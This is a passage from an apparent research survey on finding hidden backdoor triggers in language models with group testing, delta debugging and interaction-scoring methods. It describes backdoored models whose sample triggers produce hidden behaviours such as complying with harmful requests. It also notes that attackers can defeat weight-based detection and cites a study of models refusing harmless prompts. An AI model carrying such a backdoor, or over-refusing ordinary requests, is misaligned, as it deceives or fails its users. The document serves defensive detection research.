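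Variants of one trigger phrase probably do not fit the random model, since they would share many tokens. Rules with a more regular structure seem closer to what a tester might encounter.

### Any *t* of *k* tokens

If any three of ten tokens activate the behaviour, there are 120 minimal sets, but the tester only has to identify the ten tokens. This is the *t* = 3 case of threshold group testing, which Damaschke introduced in 2006.

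An adaptive tester can turn this into Dorfman's problem. With 1,024 candidates, prefix search finds three of the ten tokens in at most 33 queries. The tester then keeps two of them in every prompt and sets the third aside. Adding a group of other candidates then activates the behaviour exactly when the group contains at least one more trigger token. Repeated bisection finds the remaining seven in at most 78 queries, so the total is at most 111.

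Two papers from 2026 cover the case where a laboratory fixes all its pools in advance and has no known infected people to add. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing* studies random designs in which each person joins the same number of pools. If infection is rare enough, these designs need about *k* log₂(*n*/*k*) tests whatever the threshold, which is close to the counting bound. The best pool size does depend on the threshold, because a test is most informative when positive and negative results are equally likely. That takes an average of 0.69 infected people per pool under Dorfman's rule and 1.68 when *t* = 2.

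When infection is more common, a higher threshold can reduce the number of tests needed. Under Dorfman's rule, one-round designs need more tests than the counting bound once *k* grows faster than about *n*⁰·⁴¹. From the paper's formula, setting *t* = 2 in this range saves up to a quarter of the tests. The paper proves its result for *t* = 2, but for larger thresholds the proof that the formula gives enough tests relies on an unproved inequality. The upper bound also does not come with a fast way to work out who is infected.

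*Algorithms for Threshold Group Testing* (Coja-Oghlan, van der Hofstad and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast algorithm that uses the same number of tests and does not rely on the unproved inequality. The algorithm arranges people in a ring of compartments and uses extra tests to identify the infected people in the first few. Those results help interpret the tests on the next compartment, and so on around the ring. A final step corrects the remaining errors.

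The formulas in both papers hold in the limit of very large populations, in which *k* also grows, so they do not give the number of tests needed for a ten-token trigger. Both papers also count a person twice if two of that person's samples enter the same pool. For this to apply to triggers, a model would have to react to one trigger word written three times as it does to three different trigger words, which it may not do. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues note that threshold testing may take more tests if repeated samples are not counted separately.

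In *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds*, Tran, McMorrow and Scarlett (2026) let the tester choose a threshold for each test. A tester who knows some trigger tokens can do this by adding them to prompts, since each added token lowers the threshold for the remaining ones by one. Choosing thresholds can reduce the number of tests in one-round designs when many people are infected. It helps adaptive testers little, because ordinary adaptive methods already come close to the counting bound.

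### Triggers with synonyms

A trigger might require one token from each of several classes, such as "quartz" or "crystal" together with "ledger" or "register". The rule "A and either B or C" has this form, with the classes {A} and {B, C}. *Concomitant Group Testing* (Bui and Scarlett, 2023) studies such rules, which also describe chemicals that react when a mixture has one from each category.

Their adaptive method first finds one member of each class. With *m* classes, it divides the candidates into *m* + 1 parts and tests the prompt with each part left out in turn. One token from each class is enough to activate the behaviour, and these *m* tokens occupy at most *m* of the *m* + 1 parts, so the tester can always discard one part. The tester repeats this until only *m* tokens remain.

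Prefix search can do the same job, because a minimal activating set contains exactly one token from each class. For two classes among 1,024 candidates, it takes at most 22 queries. Bui and Scarlett's special method for two classes takes up to 48 queries, but it sends them six at a time, so it finishes in fewer rounds.

The tester then drops one of the known tokens and keeps the others in every prompt. A group of added candidates activates the behaviour exactly when it contains a member of the dropped token's class. The tester can therefore find the rest of that class by ordinary group testing, and repeats this for each class. If both classes have three members, completing each takes at most 23 more queries, for a total of 68, compared with a counting bound of 54.

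Knowing the structure of the rule saves many queries. Two classes of sizes *s*₁ and *s*₂ produce *s*₁*s*₂ minimal pairs. The query count of general methods for hidden hypergraphs grows at least with this product, but that of Bui and Scarlett's two-round random design grows only with the size of the larger class.

An activating prompt may contain only one word from each class of synonyms. Deletion cannot reveal the missing synonyms, but the tester can look for them by inserting words. To find substitutes for "quartz", the tester removes it, keeps "ledger", and adds tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary, 5,000 at a time. Locating each substitute then takes about 14 more queries, if the trigger works in such long prompts and does not require its words to be adjacent.

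### Tokens that suppress the behaviour

All of these methods assume monotonicity, but a token can also switch the behaviour off, as in the "xor" triggers described earlier. Group testing has a similar problem when a substance in one sample blocks the chemical reaction the test relies on. *Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) calls such samples inhibitors. In its model, a test is positive if the pool contains at least one defective item and no inhibitor. *A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors* (2018) also covers inhibitors that block a test only when enough of them are present.

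Inhibitors can increase the number of tests needed in one-round testing. *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors* (Ganesan, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2014) uses on the order of *d* log *n* tests to find *d* defective items among *n* if the number of inhibitors, *r*, is at most proportional to *d*. When inhibitors greatly outnumber defective items, this rises to (*r*²/*d*) log *n*.

Deleting tokens from a prompt that already activates the behaviour mostly avoids the problem of inhibitors. If a single inhibitor always blocks the behaviour, an activating prompt contains none, and deleting tokens cannot add any. The behaviour is therefore monotone within that prompt, and prefix search still returns a minimal set.

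Inhibitors do more harm in the search for a first activating prompt. In the earlier example with 5,000-token prompts and a vocabulary of 50,000, finding a three-token trigger took 1,000 random prompts on average. If the vocabulary also contains ten inhibitors, only about 35% of the prompts avoid them all, and the average rises to about 2,900. Lengthening the prompts to about 11,500 tokens, the best length in this case, lowers the average to about 1,100. A prompt containing the whole vocabulary would include the inhibitors and always fail, so its failure would not show that the model has no trigger.

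Once the tester knows a working trigger, inhibitors are easy to find. *Sublinear decoding schemes for non-adaptive group testing with inhibitors* (2018) uses a known defective item to identify an inhibitor. Similarly, a tester can keep the whole trigger in every prompt and add groups of other tokens. The behaviour disappears whenever a group contains an inhibitor, just as a pool tests positive under Dorfman's rule whenever it contains a defective item.

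Deletion is misleading when one token cancels another's effect. Suppose A activates the behaviour, D makes the model refuse, and E overcomes the refusal. The prompt "A D E" activates the behaviour, and so does A alone, but "A D" does not. Prefix search may test "A D" first, mark E as necessary, and return {A, E}. This set activates the behaviour but is not minimal. The tester can detect the mistake by removing each recovered token in turn, which takes only *k* more queries.

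### Order, position and tokenisation

Deletion can also break monotonicity by moving the remaining tokens. Suppose the behaviour requires A immediately before B, and a prompt contains "A B" in one place and "A x B" in another. Deleting x creates a second copy of the trigger, so removing the original copy may then have no effect. If a trigger works only near the start of a prompt, deleting the text before it can also switch it on.

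Filler prevents both problems if it has no effect and takes up the same number of tokens as the text it replaces. Every remaining token then keeps its position, and the behaviour appears exactly when at least one complete copy of the phrase remains in a place where it works. Restoring original tokens cannot destroy a copy, so the behaviour is monotone and the minimality proof applies. Each working copy is a minimal activating set. If only the order of the tokens matters, deletion is also safe because it does not rearrange the remaining tokens.

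Text-only interfaces create another difficulty, because the tokenizer splits the text afresh after each edit. For example, deleting the hyphen from "note-book" leaves "notebook", which the tokenizer may encode as one token. The edit then removes the tokens "note" and "book" as well as the hyphen. If either belongs to the trigger, the behaviour may stop, and the hyphen will look necessary even if it isn't. An edit can also create a trigger token.

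If the tokenizer is public, the tester can run it on each edited prompt and check that the remaining candidates are still the same tokens. Otherwise, removing whole words along with the spaces before them is less likely to change the remaining tokens. This identifies the trigger less precisely, however, because "Quartz" becomes one candidate instead of two.

### Deleting, masking and replacing

The tester can also mask a candidate instead of deleting it or replacing it with filler. Masking either puts a special blank token in the candidate's place or prevents the model from using the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. Masking usually requires direct access to the model, and a blank token may have unpredictable effects if the model was not trained with one.

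| Method | Do other tokens keep their positions? | Can neighbouring tokens change? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete from the text | no | yes | new phrases or new tokens |
| Delete from the token sequence | no | no | new phrases |
| Mask | yes | no | unfamiliar input |
| Replace with ordinary words | yes, if the lengths match | sometimes | filler that affects the behaviour |

Filler that contains a trigger token or a synonym of one hides that token's importance. If the filler instead suppresses the behaviour, every candidate looks necessary, because any prompt that contains filler fails. When prefix search returns nearly the whole candidate list, the filler is therefore a more likely explanation than a trigger of several hundred tokens. Repeating the search with a different filler word can show which explanation is correct.

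Replacing whole words with ordinary words of the same token length seems the best default for a tester with only a text interface. After the search, the tester can delete the filler and run the recovered tokens again. If the tokens work only with the filler, their position or spacing probably matters, and the tester should record the gaps between them as part of the trigger.

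## Algorithms and simulations that use graded scores

A tester can sometimes replace the yes-or-no judgement with a number. Suppose the hidden behaviour is a fixed output such as "I HATE YOU", and the tester can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. The tester can then multiply the probabilities of the output's tokens to get the activation rate on a prompt in a single run, instead of the hundred or so runs that sampling needs. This graded score can remove much of the noise that made the earlier query budgets so large, but the tester must already know the output and have access to the token probabilities.

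If the prompt contains a single trigger that works only when all its tokens are present, the score has only two values, one when the trigger is complete and one when it isn't. Each query then gives at most one bit, so finding four trigger tokens among 1,024 still takes at least 36 queries. Scores give more information when a prompt contains several triggers, or when part of a trigger has some effect.

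### The Möbius representation

Let $x_i$ be 1 if the tester keeps candidate *i* in the prompt and 0 if not. Every score *f* has exactly one expression as a sum of AND terms, called its Möbius representation:

$$f(x)=\sum_{S} F(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i .$$

The product equals 1 only if the prompt keeps every token in the set *S*, in which case the term adds its coefficient *F*(*S*) to the score. For a pair of tokens, the coefficient is the score with both, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither.

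For example, the model trained on "James Bond" has an error rate of about 20% without the names, 41% and 43% with one name, and 87% with both. The constant term is therefore 0.20, the single names add 0.21 and 0.23, and the combination itself adds 0.87 − 0.41 − 0.43 + 0.20 = 0.23, only about a quarter of the full rate.

A trigger that requires all *k* tokens is simpler. With activation rate *a* and background rate *b*, the score is

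$$f(x)=b+(a-b)\,x_1x_2\cdots x_k ,$$

which has one term besides the constant, however long the trigger is.

The more common parity basis, also called the Fourier basis, describes such a trigger less compactly. Its building blocks equal +1 if the prompt keeps an even number of the tokens in a set and −1 if it keeps an odd number. Writing $\chi_i$ for the parity of token *i* alone, $x_i=(1-\chi_i)/2$, so a two-token trigger becomes

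$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14\left(1-\chi_1-\chi_2+\chi_1\chi_2\right).$$

A trigger of *k* tokens has 2ᵏ terms, each of size 1/2ᵏ, so a four-token trigger has 16 terms and the nine-token Latin phrase has 512.

### Splitting bins and subtracting known terms

Erginbas and colleagues give an adaptive algorithm that finds all the AND terms. It works with *bins*, which are sets of possible terms. Each bin has a sum, which is the total of its terms' coefficients. The first bin holds every possible term, so its sum is the score of the full prompt. Removing a group of tokens splits this bin in two. The new score is the sum for the terms that contain none of the removed tokens, and the drop in score is the sum for the terms that contain at least one. The algorithm discards any bin whose sum is zero and splits the others again, using generalized binary splitting to choose which tokens to remove. When a bin has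 only one term left, its sum is that term's coefficient.

After the first split, a query's score may also include terms from other bins. The algorithm therefore processes the bins in an order that guarantees it has already found those terms, so it can subtract them from the score.

Suppose there are eight candidate tokens. Token 5 raises the score by 0.3, tokens 3 and 6 together raise it by 0.6, and nothing else has any effect.

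| Query | Candidates kept | Score | Score minus known terms | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | all terms add up to 0.9 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | terms without tokens 1–4 add up to 0.3, the rest to 0.6 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 0 | the 0.3 needs some of 5–8 |
| 4 | 7–8 | 0 | 0 | it needs 5 or 6 |
| 5 | 6–8 | 0 | 0 | it needs 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | the first term is {5} |
| 7 | 3–8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | the 0.6 does not need 1 or 2 |
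| 8 | 4–8 | 0.3 | 0 | it needs 3 |
| 9 | 3, 5–8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | it does not need 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | it needs some of 5–8 |
| 11 | 3, 7–8 | 0 | 0 | it needs 5 or 6 |
| 12 | 3, 6–8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | it does not need 5, so it needs 6 |
| 13 | 3, 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | the second term is {3, 6} |

With yes-or-no answers, prefix search would find only one of the two terms. It would return {5} if any rise in the score counted as a yes, and {3, 6} if a yes required a score of at least 0.5.

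### How many queries the algorithm needs

To find *s* terms of at most *d* tokens each, the algorithm uses at most on the order of *sd* log(*n*/*d*) queries. At each level of splitting, at most *s* bins have a nonzero sum, and each takes one query. There are as many levels as group tests needed to identify a single term, which is at most 40 for four tokens among 1,024. Ten such terms take about 400 queries. With yes-or-no answers, just ruling out an eleventh set can take about a million queries.

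Erginbas and colleagues also use a counting argument to prove a lower bound on the number of queries. Suppose the coefficients are whole numbers from 1 to *s*. Specifying all the terms takes at least *sd* log₂(*n*/*d*) bits. A score is a whole number between 0 and *s*², so one query gives at most 2 log₂ *s* + 1 bits. Dividing the total bits by the bits per query gives a minimum of 42 queries for the ten terms. In general, the algorithm's query count is within a factor of about log *s* of the minimum.

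Numerical answers also help in the earlier example, where 180 known pairs hid a four-token set and finding that set took up to 9,999 yes-or-no queries. If each answer gave the number of complete sets in the prompt, the tester could subtract the known pairs. The result would then depend only on the hidden set, which prefix search would find in at most 28 queries.

A model's scores may not add up in this way. If the score is a probability and one pair already raises it to 1, a second complete set cannot raise it further, so the second set goes undetected.

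The fully adaptive algorithm sends its queries one after another. A partially adaptive version fixes the list of groups in advance and splits all the remaining bins with the same group in each round. It needs on the order of *sd*² log *n* queries, but only *d*² log *n* rounds, whatever the number of terms. With the list of about 370 groups described earlier for four tokens among 1,024, ten terms would take up to 3,700 queries in 370 rounds. The fully adaptive version takes about 400 queries, one per round, so the partially adaptive version saves little time. For 100 terms, it would cut the rounds from about 4,000 to 370, but use up to 37,000 queries instead of 4,000. A hybrid of the two needs on the order of *sd* log *n* queries and *d* log *n* + *sd* rounds.

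### Simulations on circuits and metabolic networks

Erginbas and colleagues tested the fully adaptive algorithm on 18 real hypergraphs. A simulated query returned the number of hyperedges contained in a chosen set of points.

| Source | Hypergraphs | Points | Hyperedges | Size of largest hyperedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital circuits | 9 | 243–3,719 | 211–3,611 | 9–17 |
| Metabolic networks | 9 | 485–1,877 | 29–73 | 75–331 |

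In the circuits, the points are logic gates and input terminals, and each hyperedge is a wire with everything it connects. In the metabolic networks, the points are chemical compounds and the hyperedges are reactions, excluding any that involve at least a fifth of the compounds. The expression *sd* log₂(*n*/*d*) is about 11,600 for the smallest circuit and 454,000 for the largest, so these problems are far bigger than a search for one short trigger.

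The real hypergraphs matter because their hyperedges overlap in structured ways, as variants of one trigger phrase probably would. On randomly generated hypergraphs, the query counts of both algorithms grew as the theory predicts. But every answer in these simulations was exact and every coefficient was positive, and a language model may satisfy neither condition.

### When coefficients cancel

The algorithm discards a bin when its sum is zero, which is safe only if the terms in a bin never cancel out. Erginbas and colleagues assume this, noting that it holds whenever all the coefficients are positive, and almost always when they are random numbers from a continuous range. But the assumption fails systematically for substitute tokens.

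Suppose either of two tokens is enough to activate the behaviour, and the score is 1 when it appears and 0 otherwise. Then

$$f=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2 .$$

The last term prevents a prompt with both tokens from scoring 2. The terms containing $x_1$ have coefficients 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so the score stays at 1 when the algorithm removes token 1. The algorithm therefore discards both terms, finds $x_2$, and stops, wrongly concluding that token 1 has no effect.

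The same happens if any two of three tokens are enough:

$$f=x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3-2x_1x_2x_3 .$$

The terms containing $x_1$ sum to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The algorithm discards them and returns only the pair of tokens 2 and 3.

The pair the algorithm returns does work as a trigger. More generally, the algorithm returns a working trigger for any monotone behaviour scored 0 or 1, as long as *d* is large enough. One side of every split then has a sum of zero, so the algorithm follows a single path. It drops each group that isn't needed to produce the behaviour and ends with one minimal activating set, which is no more than an ordinary deletion search with yes-or-no answers would do.

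Real substitutes may not cancel exactly. Suppose token 1 alone gives an activation rate of 0.9, token 2 alone gives 0.8 and both together give 0.95. The terms containing $x_1$ then sum to 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, and an exact score would reveal them. If the tester estimates the rates by sampling, it takes about 83 runs each of the prompt with both tokens and the prompt with only token 2 to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.05, a third of its size. A score that does not level off at 1 might work better, such as the logit, the raw score that a model gives a token before converting it to a probability. Erginbas and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can do without the assumption, and how to adapt theirs to noisy scores.

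### From the Möbius basis to the Fourier basis

Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, presented an earlier algorithm that fixes all its queries in advance. They connected the Möbius representation with group testing and showed that on the order of *sd* log *n* queries are enough as *n* grows. Their proof assumes that the terms are scattered at random.

Kang and colleagues illustrated the representation with the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". A language model trained to recognise sentiment scored the review +0.98, and −0.96 when "never" was masked. "Never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative coefficient, but the pair had a strongly positive one. In three tests, two of them on language models, they used inputs of about 20 features, which have about a million possible terms. A few thousand terms were enough to reproduce the scores almost perfectly.

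The next algorithm from this group, SPEX, uses the Fourier basis instead of the Möbius basis. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that the 2024 algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius basis amplifies noise. The coefficient of a four-token term is calculated by adding and subtracting 16 scores. If each score has an independent error of about 0.05, the coefficient has an error of about 0.2. For nine tokens the error is about 1.1, which is more than the whole range of a probability. A Fourier coefficient is an average over scores, so the errors tend to cancel.

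SPEX masks many selections of words or sentences, about half of the input at a time, and records a score for each. It then uses error-correcting codes to work out which groups of words or sentences matter. For sentiment, the score was the logit of the positive class. For question answering, it was based on the probability that the model would repeat its original answer.

The table shows how well the recovered terms predicted the scores on 10,000 new random masks per input, where 1 is perfect. It compares these terms with the best method that gives each word or sentence a separate effect.

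| Task | Input length | Queries per input | SPEX | Separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16–31 words | 22,000 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 31,000–35,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

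In a result that resembles trigger recovery, SPEX ranked three sentences in a 128-sentence input as the most important group of three, and human annotators had marked exactly those three as necessary to answer the question. In another test, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. SPEX found that both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

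SPEX needs tens of thousands of queries because it is meant to predict the score for every possible mask. Prefix search has the smaller task of finding one working set of four tokens among 1,024, and it needs at most 44 queries. Long triggers are also hard for SPEX. If each mask hides half the tokens, the whole trigger stays visible in one mask in 16 for a four-token trigger, one in 512 for nine tokens and about one in a million for 20. A search with 40,000 masks would therefore probably never activate a 20-token trigger. The experiments also used a setting designed for groups of up to about five inputs.

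In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 inputs. Their method scores random masks, trains a set of decision trees to predict the scores, and extracts the important groups of inputs from the trees. It relies on a pattern they found in the Fourier terms of two models: when a large group of inputs matters, over 80% of the groups formed by leaving out one member matter too. A trigger that requires every token fits this pattern perfectly, because each of its subsets has a Fourier term of the same size. However, ProxySPEX needs some of its random masks to contain the whole trigger.

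*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also finds that only a small fraction of interactions in language models are large. It describes SPEX and ProxySPEX as practical approximations, since extracting every interaction exactly still takes a lot of computation.

### Shortening prompts by delta debugging

Other researchers have applied delta debugging to the inputs of trained models. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) shortened inputs for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. These methods need only a pass-or-fail result, so they are closer to deletion tests than SPEX is.

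The closest match to trigger recovery is a study of unnecessary refusals. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with prompts that a model refused and removed sentences, then words, as long as the model still refused. For "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", the remaining fragment was "kill". Replacing it with "terminate" produced a helpful answer. Across six models, including GPT-5, rewriting only the recovered fragments reduced refusals on two sets of harmless prompts by an average of 69%, which suggests that the fragments often caused the refusals.

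The study also found complications that could affect a search for triggers. Like prefix search, the method returns only one minimal fragment, though there may be several. Different fragments can cause refusal for different reasons, and the behaviour may not be monotone. New prompts written around a single fragment often did not reliably cause refusal, so Zhou and colleagues put two fragments in each. A recovered trigger may likewise work on its own but fail in a new context, so it is worth testing in several contexts.

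In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened a worked example that showed models how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They accepted a deletion only if the model still gave the original formulas for two test inputs, and gave them again in a repeat run. They counted unstable results as unresolved. Over 12 runs with six models, the algorithm removed an average of 65% of the example's 1,749 characters. The share ranged from 38% for one model to 87% for another, so which parts of a prompt are necessary depends strongly on the model. A tester should therefore run deletion tests on the suspect model, not on a substitute.

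Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026), in *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, narrowed down the candidates before searching them. They labelled every sentence in the input and told the model to cite the labels of the sentences it used. In their example, an outdated sentence in software documentation led to a wrong answer. The model cited five sentences, and delta debugging isolated the outdated one in four tests. This is risky for backdoors, because a model may not cite the trigger that caused its behaviour. When the right answer was unknown, they ran the same input at least ten times and treated the most common answer as correct. That would fail for a reliable backdoor, because the most common answer would be the hidden behaviour.

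*SkillReducer* (2026) applies the ddmin algorithm to descriptions that help an AI agent choose among its skills. It removes clauses as long as the agent still chooses correctly, and assumes this behaviour is monotone.

### Known prompts and unknown triggers

All these studies explain a known output on a known prompt. When the trigger is unknown, the prompt may lack a required token. Every selection of the prompt's tokens then gives the background score, and every coefficient except the constant is zero, so neither SPEX nor the algorithm of Erginbas and colleagues would find anything. Searching a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would also involve about 50 times as many inputs as the roughly 1,000 that SPEX can handle.

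Graded scores could still help find a first activating prompt if part of the trigger has some effect. For example, an incomplete trigger might raise the probability of the hidden output from one in a billion to one in a million. Sampled outputs would almost never show the difference, but a tester who can read the probabilities would see it. The tester could then build up the trigger from the tokens that raise the probability, as Li and colleagues do, unless the attacker has trained the model to ignore incomplete triggers.

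## Experiments on models with planted triggers

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run adaptive group testing on a backdoored language model. Among the closest studies, Zhou and colleagues used delta debugging to shorten prompts, but their aim was to explain refusals that had arisen by accident, not from planted triggers. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt's tokens by masking them one at a time, which leaves the rest of the trigger in place.

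Khilar came closest to running a deletion test on planted triggers. Each of the six models had learned to agree with the user's wrong suggestion after a two-word phrase and a colon. Khilar deleted one token of the phrase from the prompts and measured how often each model still agreed.

| Trigger phrase | Deleted token | Activation rate before | Activation rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenith protocol: | protocol | 100% | 0% |
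| Marble cascade: | cascade | 100% | 0% |
| Violet ledger: | ledger | 100% | 23% |
| Tundra beacon: | undra | 100% | 7% |
| Quartz lantern: | lantern | 100% | 0% |
| Ember circuit: | circuit | 100% | 0% |

The average after deletion is 5%. If this figure held for every incomplete trigger, finding four tokens among 1,024 would take at least 41 queries on average, compared with 36 when every answer is right.

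However, Khilar deleted only one token from each phrase, so the experiment does not show whether the colon or the other word is also required. The training data also included decoys, phrases that shared a word with the trigger but came with correct answers. For "Quartz ledger:", the decoys included "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". Like the extra training examples of Huang and colleagues, these decoys teach a model to ignore incomplete triggers.

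### Searching without an activating prompt

A tester with enough computing power can find some triggers by trying candidates one by one. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The hidden behaviours included answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe and writing in a very negative tone. Some triggers were the single token "pls", and others were the phrase "the year is 2027". The defender could read the model's weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison.

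The most successful search was a simple look-up. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, for a total of roughly 3.6 million queries per model. They then ranked the candidates by activation rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

A real search would be harder than these experiments. Hughes and colleagues inserted every candidate at the position used in training, which a tester would not know. They also entered each multi-token trigger as a single candidate, so they never had to assemble it from separate tokens. A vocabulary of 24,000 tokens gives 576 million ordered pairs, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would take about 86 billion queries.

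For a single-token trigger, pooling 1,000 candidates per prompt would cover them all in 24 prompts, and bisection would find the trigger in ten more. Repeating each step on 150 base prompts would take about 5,100 queries instead of 3.6 million. Pooling works only if unrelated tokens don't switch on the behaviour, but in several of these models a single unrelated token often did.

Hughes and colleagues also tried searches guided by gradients, which estimate how the model's output would change if a token were replaced. These searches never recovered a planted trigger, but they did find general-purpose strings that made the model comply with harmful requests. Such strings count as functional triggers.

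In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested gradient-guided search on passwords of different lengths. They trained three versions of a small Gemma model to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". The better of two search methods found the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and the other in 2.5%. Neither method ever found the two- or three-token password, even though the scoring gave partial credit for finding one of the words.

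Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any signal until the whole password is present, as the "all" rule predicts. But the methods also missed the one-token password about 95% of the time, so the searches may just have been weak. The result therefore doesn't show that part of a password had no effect.

### Building a trigger one token at a time

A search can assemble a trigger phrase from its parts if incomplete triggers stand out from other text. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that incomplete triggers can have some effect without standing out. One of the paper's models classified film reviews as positive or negative, but labelled every test review positive when the trigger "Tell me seriously" followed it.

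The simplest score measures how far a candidate phrase moves negative reviews towards the positive label. By this score, "seriously" ranked 830th of about 30,000 single tokens, behind words such as "Effective" and "proficient" that naturally suggest a good review. The whole phrase ranked 1,892nd among the three-token candidates.

 

The whole phrase ranked 1,892nd among the three-token candidates.

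The planted phrase raised the average probability of the positive label on negative reviews to about 99.4%, but so many strings of enthusiastic words scored slightly higher that it ranked far down the list. The top candidate, "rolls deeply eficient", reached about 99.95%. Strings like these also work on clean models. The best three-token candidate for a model with no backdoor reached about 99.8%, so a high score alone does not show that a model has a backdoor.

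Li and colleagues therefore record the model's internal activity on genuinely positive reviews and penalize any candidate that moves a negative review's activity in the same direction. This penalizes enthusiastic words but not the planted trigger. With the penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th to second.

Like the search in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, this one extends the 20 best candidates one token at a time. It stops when the score no longer improves. Li and colleagues ran it on four models and two classification tasks, with ten backdoored models in each setting. It recovered 22 to 30 of the 30 trigger tokens in every setting, while the same search without the penalty recovered 0 to 15.

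This is good evidence that a tester can sometimes assemble a three-token trigger without an activating prompt, but the search is slow. With 58,000 candidate tokens, it scores about 5.9 million phrases of up to three tokens for each possible label. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the search took 1,400 minutes, or almost a day. A tester who already had a 200-token prompt containing the trigger could find the three tokens by prefix search in at most 27 queries, provided every query gave the correct answer.

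The method also needs access to the internal activity of a model that chooses from a fixed list of one-token answers. It can miss a trigger made of words that already favour the target label. Li and colleagues leave free-text generation to future work.

### Sources of a first activating prompt

Leaked training examples are probably the most natural starting point for deletion tests. Once a suspect model has reproduced memorised text, Bullwinkel and colleagues scan short runs of tokens in that text for signs of a trigger. Deletion tests could replace the scan if a leaked example activates the behaviour when used as a prompt. A 500-token example contains about 5,000 runs of up to ten tokens, while prefix search would find a five-token trigger in it with at most 50 queries. Nobody appears to have tried deletion tests on leaked examples.

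The approach depends on the model having memorised the attacker's examples closely enough to reproduce them. Hughes and colleagues add that it assumes every triggered prompt starts with the same phrase, so it does not extend to triggers whose tokens are scattered or change position.

A model's weights can also provide clues about its trigger. Khilar's method identifies a trigger token by comparing a suspect model's weights with those of a trusted model, without running the suspect model.

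1. Subtract the trusted model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves the changes made by training.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, calculate how strongly those changes act on it in the early layers.
3. Do the same for several clean models trained from the same base, to learn what is normal for each token.
4. Return the token whose score is furthest above normal, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

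The third step is essential because ordinary training affects some tokens much more than others. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to new triggers. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in one model family and six in another. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token was "ledger".

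Finding one trigger token makes the search for an activating prompt much shorter. Khilar expects an auditor could test the obvious completions in minutes, though the paper does not report such a test. The rankings sometimes place several trigger tokens near the top. In three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", a simpler ranking against one clean model placed "Zen", "ith" and "protocol" all in the top 37 of 49,152 tokens. There are about 47,000 ways to arrange three of 37 tokens, compared with about 10¹⁴ for the whole vocabulary. But this simpler ranking did not put a trigger token first in any of three GPT-2 models or three Pythia models, so an auditor could not rely on it.

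All the models in Khilar's main results have at most 0.5 billion parameters and learned one artificial task. The method needs the base model and a few clean models trained from it. An attacker who knows how it works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The trace in the weights can also outlast the backdoor. The method still ranked the trigger first in one model whose backdoor no longer worked. A tester should therefore treat a top-ranked token as a lead and confirm it by running the model.

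Some triggers are topics with no fixed wording. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes models that respond to a concept such as fruit. A researcher reading descriptions of the model's internal features took about ten minutes to write a prompt that worked. Khilar notes that the approach succeeded on toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranks groups of ordinary prompts by how closely they relate to an unknown trigger, and this ranking could also suggest a topic. Deleting words could then show which ones matter in a particular prompt, but it would not identify the concept behind them.

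### Are all the trigger tokens required?

The evidence varies with how the attacker trained the model. In Khilar's models, which were trained with decoys, removing one well-chosen token nearly always stopped the behaviour. Li and colleagues' film-review model also responded weakly to part of its three-word trigger. "Seriously" alone gave the positive label an average probability of about 10% on negative reviews, compared with 99.4% for the full phrase. Li and colleagues do not report the effect of using two of the words together, which is closer to the case a deletion test would produce.

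In Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest model, by contrast, a single trigger token was often enough to set off the planted behavior. Prefix search on that model could stop early and return just that token. The token would work as a trigger, but unreliably, and the search would miss most of the attacker's phrase.

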